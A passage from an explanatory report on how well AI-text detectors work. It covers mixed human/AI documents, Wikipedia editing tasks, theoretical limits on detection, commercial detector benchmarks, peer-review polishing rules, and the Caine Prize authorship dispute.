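| New text from detailed notes | 0.842 | 0.752 | 0.771 | 0.807 |

Detection scores were lower when the model wrote less of the document, which is consistent with human passages diluting the signal in a document-level score. Spreading the same amount of model text over several gaps usually made detection even harder. Giving the model detailed notes also lowered the scores, even though it wrote every word. The notes contain facts and structure from the human original, so they leave the model fewer choices.

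Averaged over all the shared-writing conditions, AUROC fell by 11.1% for the ten zero-shot detectors and 13.3% for the seven trained ones. That small gap is weak evidence about the two approaches, because Yang and colleagues used the trained detectors as published, including OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector, which scored below 0.5 even on plain continuations.

The zero-shot detectors tended to weaken under the same conditions because they all use related statistics from a language model. Among the trained detectors, BLOOMZ-3B led on continuations and topic-only prompts but fell behind ReMoDetect on rewritten text. Yang and colleagues conclude that supervision "redistributes" a detector's sensitivity without removing the underlying shift. In practice, running several zero-shot tests on a shared text may add little independent evidence, while a trained detector's weak spots depend on its training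 and are hard to predict.

Finding where the author changes proved difficult too. When the model had written only the last 15–35% of a text, a trained DeBERTa-based detector found no boundary in 71% of cases. A statistical method that looks for jumps in sentence scores proposed an average of 4.5 boundaries where there was one. In *HACo-Det*, by contrast, DeBERTa labelled sentences almost perfectly, but the encoder had learned mainly from English, which must have made it less accurate on Chinese text.

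### Editing tasks on Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors seldom ask a model simply to write an article. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) imitated the tasks they report using models for, including writing or continuing a paragraph from retrieved sources, summarising an article, and making a biased sentence neutral. Six models from the GPT-4o period did these tasks in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Half of each test set was human-written, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

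Four ready-made detectors were 92% to 98% accurate on English articles that GPT-4o wrote from a title alone, but 47% to 73% accurate on the editing tasks. Binoculars fell from 97% on the articles to 56% on opening paragraphs and 47% on continued ones. Part of the drop may come from length, since a paragraph is shorter than an article, but Quaremba and colleagues didn't examine length closely. Length clearly matters for the neutrality task, where trained detectors averaged 64% on English sentences and 80% on English paragraphs.

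Classifiers trained on each task did much better than the ready-made ones, averaging 83% to 92% on writing and summarising. How well they transferred depended on their training data. The researchers trained mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder, on English paragraphs and summaries by GPT-4o. It was 91% accurate on other text of the same kind, 93% on articles written from a title, and about 88% on news and reviews. When trained on the title-only articles instead, it was 100% accurate on those and 50% on the editing tasks. The tokens that most influenced this second version included the marks that format section headings, a shortcut of the kind mirrored training pairs are meant to prevent.

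Training on the harder text therefore helped with the easier text, but training on the easier text rarely helped with the harder text. This difference was smaller in Vietnamese, where the classifier trained on title-only articles still reached 76% on the editing tasks. Training on one editing task also did not prepare a detector for the others. In English, a classifier trained on continued paragraphs did no better than guessing on the remaining tasks.

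### Is there a limit to detection?

These losses raise the question of whether good enough models, or enough rewriting, could make detection impossible. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every detector:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance introduced earlier (0 for identical distributions, 1 for no overlap). Under the error limit given there, a detector's FPR and miss rate must add up to at least 1 − TV, so its TPR can't exceed FPR + TV or 1, whichever is smaller. A plot of this upper limit against the FPR starts at TV, rises in a straight line to 1, and stays there. The area under the plot is the right-hand side of the formula.

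| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.5 + 0.89 − 0.396 = 0.994 | 90% |

The last row shows that catching 90% of model text at a 1% FPR requires two distributions that hardly overlap.

Sadasivan and colleagues then argue that TV will shrink as models improve, which would make reliable detection steadily harder. This is an assumption. They acknowledge that the true TV between real texts is extremely difficult to estimate, because there are far too many possible texts to count how often each occurs. Their evidence comes from artificial sequences of three tokens and from GPT-2, where they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell as the models grew. But merging tokens into groups can only hide differences, so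 apart from sampling error these estimates are lower than the true TV, which may not have fallen with them.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but object that it considers only one text at a time. Their example is a social-media account with many posts, all written by a person or all by a program. If the posts are independent, the total variation distance between collections of human and AI posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows, which raises the upper bound on AUROC.

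Suppose a detector flags 60% of model posts and 40% of human posts, the largest gap possible when the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of post is 0.2. If it judges an account by one post, it is right 60% of the time. If it uses the majority result from 25 posts, it is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 posts, about 98%. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV requires about four times as many. A longer passage also helps because each sentence adds evidence, although sentences in one essay are far from independent.

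*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the debate, likewise describes the original conclusion as too pessimistic because it leaves out the length and number of texts. The reply helps a platform investigating an account more than a teacher with one essay. It also assumes a single author throughout, so it doesn't cover someone who writes some posts and generates others, or who edits each one.

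Both theorems show what follows from a given total variation distance (TV), but not what that distance is for a current model. TV has no single value because it depends on the prompt, the sampling settings, any later editing and the group of human writers used for comparison. A high theoretical limit on detection performance also doesn't guarantee that any existing detector reaches it.

Test results can set a lower bound on the TV. Since the TPR can't exceed FPR + TV, the TV must be at least the TPR minus the FPR. The best chatbot in the tests by Desai and colleagues had a TPR of 97% and an FPR near zero, so the TV for those collections is at least roughly 0.97. A poor result doesn't give a useful bound. If a detector catches only 3% of the text from a model fine-tuned to imitate an author, the two distributions may be nearly identical, or the detector may be missing differences that another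 could find.

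## How well do the detectors in use perform?

OpenAI reported that the trained classifier it released in early 2023 caught 26% of AI-written text and flagged 9% of human text. It was therefore only about three times as likely to flag an AI text as a human one, and OpenAI withdrew it later that year. The detectors that schools, publishers and conferences now use do far better on unedited text, but they are weaker when someone asks a model to imitate a particular writer or polish a human draft.

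### Error rates on six kinds of writing

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai with an open RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2's output. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from old novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumé passages and 100 restaurant reviews. They then had four models write a counterpart to each passage at a temperature of 0.7, with instructions to keep the original's substance and structure without copying its wording.

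The table gives each detector's errors when it flags everything that scores above 0.5.

| Detector | Human text flagged | GPT-4.1 text missed | Claude Opus 4 text missed | Claude Sonnet 4 text missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
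| RoBERTa (GPT-2) | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

RoBERTa missed little AI-generated text because it flagged almost everything. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78 depending on the genre and the source model, so no threshold would have made it reliable. Jabarian and Imas conclude that commercial detectors outperform open ones, but this RoBERTa detector was built to detect text from a 2019 model. David's RoBERTa classifiers, which were trained on text from the same models they were tested on, caught at least 95% of the AI-generated text at a 1% false-positive rate.

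Jabarian and Imas rank Pangram first. But at this threshold GPTZero missed less text than Pangram from three of the four models, so Pangram's lead depends on how heavily one weighs false alarms. Pangram looks stronger when the researchers choose a separate threshold for each detector and genre to maximize TPR minus FPR. Its FPR then stays below 1% in every genre, and it misses at most 2% of any model's text. However, they chose those thresholds using the same texts they tested on, and Pangram's best threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. A user without labelled examples couldn't find those values, so the table is a better guide to ordinary use.

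The paper recommends that an institution start from a "policy cap", the highest FPR it is willing to accept, and compare detectors by their TPR at that cap rather than at a fixed 1% FPR. A university might set a low cap because a false accusation does serious harm, while a website screening product reviews might tolerate more false alarms.

Pangram was the only detector that met a 0.5% cap on the false positive rate without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. At the strictest cap, 0.01%, it missed only about 1% of the text from most models, while GPTZero and Originality.ai did poorly. But the test included only 1,992 human passages, so a detector could meet the strictest cap only by flagging none of them as AI, and a detector that flags none could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 0.15%.

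Short passages were harder to classify. On texts under 50 words, Pangram's AUROC stayed above 0.96 in every group, but GPTZero's fell as low as 0.78, and Originality.ai did not score some of the texts. The researchers also ran all the AI text through StealthGPT, a humanizer. After that, GPTZero missed about half or more of the AI text in most genres. Originality.ai missed around 5% of the longer passages and up to 21% in some groups of shorter ones, while Pangram caught nearly all the longer passages.

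These results go out of date quickly. GPTZero later tested its December 2025 version on the same collection and reported that it wrongly flagged one human text, down from about 14, and missed 52 of 7,968 AI texts. It reported that Pangram also wrongly flagged one human text and missed 85 AI texts. These figures are weak evidence about unfamiliar writing because they come from a vendor, the texts were already available, and GPTZero trains on datasets from the same domains.

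### Text that imitates a particular author

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of the three commercial detectors available in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 passages written before 2022, each about 500 words long. They included five passages from each of 99 well-known authors and were divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. A coding agent chose the authors, extracted the passages from archived copies and checked the wording and dates against the sources.

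Three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then wrote two passages for each author. For the first, the model read five of the author's passages and wrote a new one in the same style on a subject it chose. For the second, Epoch AI gave the same model a plain request on that subject, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". The two sets of 297 passages therefore cover the same topics and differ mainly in whether the model was imitating someone. Epoch AI removed titles and headings, which a detector might have used as a shortcut, and shortened GPT-5.5's passages because they were about 1.5 times the requested length.

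| | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero (May 2026) | Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Basic prompt, missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Imitation, missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitated fiction, missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitated blogs, missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitated scientific writing, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

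Gemini's imitations of scientists were the hardest for Pangram, which missed 16 of 33, and for GPTZero, which missed 12. Originality.ai had the most trouble with GPT-5.5's scientific writing, missing 13 of 33. These groups are small, so the margins of error are wide, about 17 percentage points for Pangram's figure. The difference between genres is much clearer, since all three detectors missed far more scientific writing than fiction. One possible reason is that the conventions of scientific papers leave both people and models fewer choices of wording.

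Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a passage "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted this verdict on an imitation as a miss because a model had written the whole passage. If "Mixed" counted as a detection, Pangram would miss 6.1% of the imitations rather than 10.1%, and GPTZero 8.8% rather than 10.8%. Neither detector labeled any human passage "Mixed".

The clean result on human text does not rule out a small error rate. Zero errors on 495 independent passages would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, and these passages are not fully independent because each writer supplied five. The writers are also well known and their work is freely available online, so the detectors' training data may include some of it. Of Originality.ai's 19 false flags, 16 were on fiction, where it flagged almost one passage in ten.

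Evading detection with five sample passages and a single prompt takes little effort, but other methods are more effective. When Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, an earlier version of Pangram detected only 3% of the resulting text. Epoch AI didn't test fine-tuning, paraphrasing tools or editing by hand.

### How GPTZero works

Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and "burstiness", or how much the predictability of the words varies across a text, which would make it similar to GLTR. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) instead describes it as a neural classifier trained on human and AI text.

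The company's own paper, *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), supports the second description. It describes the detector as a neural network trained on labelled examples, a design the company chose because it outperforms zero-shot methods on text like its training data. Saha and colleagues also cite a GPTZero document whose title mentions both zero-shot and supervised methods, so the perplexity description may come from an earlier version. According to Epoch AI, the other two products are also trained classifiers, so its test compared three trained detectors and no zero-shot ones.

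GPTZero's network sorts documents into three classes, "Human", "AI" and "Mixed", and also scores each sentence. Training minimises a combined loss:

L = L(document) + α × L(sentences)

Both terms are cross-entropy losses, and α sets the weight given to the sentences. In a two-class detector, a score of 50% could mean that half the document is AI-written or that there is a 50% chance that the whole document is. The third class removes this ambiguity. The company collects new training data partly in response to users who dispute a verdict. The developers group the disputed documents to find kinds of writing that the training data underrepresents.

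Adam and colleagues also tested GPTZero against its competitors on abstracts, essays, creative writing, product reviews and paper reviews, with AI text from models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They report that only GPTZero kept its false positive rate below 1% in every genre while catching more than 97% of the AI text, and that Pangram caught less than 90% in some genres. Jabarian and Imas, who have no stake in either company, had earlier ranked Pangram above GPTZero. The two studies used different versions and texts, but a buyer has good reason to give more weight to independent tests.

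### Telling a polished review from a generated one

Many scientific conferences let reviewers use a language model to improve the grammar and clarity of a review, but not to write it. Saha and colleagues tested whether detectors can enforce such a rule. They took 3,499 human-written reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models produce new versions with different amounts of human input. The table shows the share of reviews that each detector classified as AI in the harder part of the collection, where the models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A "Mixed" verdict doesn't count as AI.

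| Kind of review | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT | Log-probability | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from the paper and guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% | 46.0% | 21.6% |
| Generated with extra reviewing advice | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% | 40.9% | 22.3% |
| Generated from a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% | 30.5% | 14.1% |
| Human, polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
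| Human | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The three zero-shot tests caught far fewer reviews than the commercial detectors, partly because the researchers set the thresholds so strictly that the tests flagged none of a separate set of human reviews. The researchers then tried to improve the tests by giving the scoring model the abstract, introduction and conclusion of the paper under review, which supply much of the prompt whose absence causes the capybara problem. With this change, log-probability caught 60% of the reviews in the first row instead of 46%, but it also flagged 4.2% of the polished reviews instead of none.

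The fourth row matters most for the rule. About 3% of reviewers who wrote their own reviews and polished them as the rule allows would be falsely accused. The rate depends on the model used for polishing. With Pangram, it ranges from 0.5% for GPT-5 to 5.5% for a Qwen model, and with GPTZero, it ranges from 1.3% to 9.2% for the same two models. Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% rate would produce 2,250 false accusations among the 75,000 reviews of a large conference. That assumes every reviewer polishes a human draft, so the real number would be lower, but it could still be in the hundreds.

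A complete ban on language models creates the opposite problem, because the detectors then have to catch polished reviews. Pangram classified 75% of them as human. GPTZero classified about 10% as human and most of the rest as "Mixed". In GPTZero's published definitions, Adam and colleagues list polished human text as a subclass of "AI". An "AI" verdict on a polished review is therefore correct under those definitions, but a conference that permits polishing would count it as an error.

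Whether a detector flags a polished review also depends on how the reviewer polished it. Pangram classified none of 100 reviews as AI after the researchers accepted every suggestion from Grammarly, a writing assistant. It classified at least 1% as AI after machine translation into another language and back. When the polishing prompt included the paper, or didn't tell the model to preserve the content, the model often added new points, and Pangram flagged many more of the results. A reviewer worried about being flagged can increase the risk by using a humanizer. After one humanizer rewrote the polished reviews, GPTZero classified 66% of them as AI, up from 3%.

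Saha and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the reviews. It caught nearly all the generated reviews and flagged 1.4% of the human reviews that a model had polished, better than either commercial detector. But when they left the Qwen model's reviews out of training, it flagged 11.5% of the human reviews Qwen had polished. A conference could face the same problem, because it can't know in advance which models its reviewers will use.

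These results affect published estimates of AI use. Pangram Labs announced that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, were AI-generated. Pangram classifies as AI 93% of reviews that an AI expanded from a person's own points, so Saha and colleagues think the estimate includes many reviews to which people contributed real judgements.

In 2026, one track of the NeurIPS conference rejected 178 submissions for heavy AI use, based largely on how much of each paper the detector Pangram had flagged. The organisers also checked authors' declarations and patterns of submission. Pangram divides long documents into sections called windows, and a review usually fits in one. If a polished paper had ten windows, each with an independent 3% chance of a false flag, the chance that at least five would be flagged is about five in a million. But the errors may not be independent, because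 one author's style runs through the whole paper.

### What a score can show about one story

A dispute over a literary prize in October 2026 brought these error rates to wide attention. On 6 October, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing for his story "The Blue Fighter" (CNN, *'An impossible argument to win'*, 2026). Five days later, *The Atlantic* published an article by the journalist Vauhini Vara alleging that AI had written it. Pangram had classified the entire story as AI-generated except for an excerpt from another author's poem, according to Mutsaka's *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI to write* (2026). Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on his own family's life. The chair of the prize, Ellah Wakatama, criticised the magazine for publishing before anyone had investigated properly (BBC, *Zimbabwean author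 denies using AI to write award-winning story*, 2026).

The story's authorship was in dispute for a month. On 11 November the trustees announced that their review had found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stood. The review included interviews with the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, according to the trustees' statement on the Caine Prize's *Press* page. An independent forensic investigator also examined the metadata of four drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The trustees concluded that detection tools alone are not a reliable basis for deciding who wrote a text.

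Vara's case relied partly on Pangram's reputation for accuracy. The company claims one error in 24,000 cases, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026). If that were the false positive rate for stories like Kundizeza's, and Pangram caught 97% of AI-written ones, it would be about 23,000 times as likely to flag an AI-written story as a human-written one. Even if only one story in a hundred were AI-written, more than 99% of flags would be correct.

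The first assumption is the weakest, because an average over many kinds of text may not hold for contemporary Zimbabwean fiction. The FPR for such fiction could be higher or lower, and a story's score would be the same either way. Suppose someone tested 150 comparable human-written stories and found no false flags. The true FPR could still be as high as 2%. At that rate, a flag would be only about 50 times as likely for an AI story as for a human one, and with the same base rate, two thirds of the flags would be wrong.

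A detector's score is also based only on the finished text. Drafts, file histories and correspondence with an editor are not conclusive either, but they are evidence of how this particular story was written, while a detector's error rate is measured on other people's writing. A reader who suspects the story because of a high score should reconsider if such records turn up.

NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) notes that all the authors accused in that year's prize scandals were nonwhite, which has raised questions about bias. The detector's error rate is only one possible source of bias. If people check some writers' work more readily than others', those writers will receive more of the false flags even when the detector has the same error rate for everyone.

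### Criticism of Pangram's evidence, and replies

The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, criticizes Pangram for reporting one error rate without the other in some case studies. Either rate means little alone, because a detector could avoid all false accusations by always answering "human", or catch all AI text by always answering "AI". One case study reports only that version 4 classified 998 of 1,000 texts from Gemini 3.8 Flash as AI, and another only that it flagged none of 25,996 student essays.

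Both case studies concern version 4 of Pangram, so together they show that it doesn't always give the same answer. But users need to know both error rates on the same kind of writing, which the case studies don't show. Independent studies by Jabarian and Imas and by Epoch AI partly fill this gap. Each measured false flags and misses on comparable texts, though with earlier versions of Pangram.

Bender is also suspicious of the perfect score on the student essays, arguing that perfect results often point to a mistake in the test, such as using texts that also appeared in the training data. The essays come from a public collection, so the detector could have been trained on them. But a perfect score isn't surprising by itself. If the true error rate were one in 24,000, a test of 25,996 essays would produce about one false flag on average, and none about a third of the time. Only a test on writing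 the company could not have seen would settle whether training overlap explains the score.

Her strongest objection is to a page on Pangram's website headlined "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction". The page's only evidence is Pangram's own scores for the stories. This argument is circular because the accuracy of those scores is in question.

Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, defends the detector with a test by the blogger Cremieux. Whitcomb reports that Cremieux ran 150 articles published in *The Pan African Review* before 2024 through Pangram, which flagged none. The share of flagged articles rose in 2024 and climbed steeply in 2025 and 2026. Some critics had argued that African writers are at special risk of being wrongly flagged because they learn to write careful, formal English, but if formal style alone caused the flags, Pangram should have flagged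 the older articles too. Pangram's chief executive told Cremieux that the company had not trained on the journal.

This is useful evidence against a large bias in that kind of writing, but the FPR could still be as high as 2%, and journal articles are a different genre from literary fiction. Whitcomb adds a smaller test that avoids contaminated training data. Pangram flagged nothing in two unpublished novels, about 70,000 words in all, that he had written years before ChatGPT, though this shows only how it treats one writer's style.

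Some verdicts also depend on the surrounding text. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer reports that Pangram would classify an AI passage as human when he placed it inside human writing, and would make the opposite error when he placed a human passage inside AI writing. These are one user's informal trials and give no error rate, but they are a reason for caution when someone submits an extract and applies the verdict to the whole work.

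Most tests of false positives, including those by Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI, and Saha and colleagues, use human writing from before ChatGPT, because its authorship is certain. But people writing now have read a lot of chatbot prose. Alex Kirshner, a journalist quoted in The Week, worries that he has begun to absorb a chatbot's habits, and runs his drafts through Pangram before publishing them. If other writers are changing in the same way, false positive rates measured on older text will be too low for current writing. Measuring the current rate would require recent texts with independent proof of who wrote them, such as essays written under supervision.
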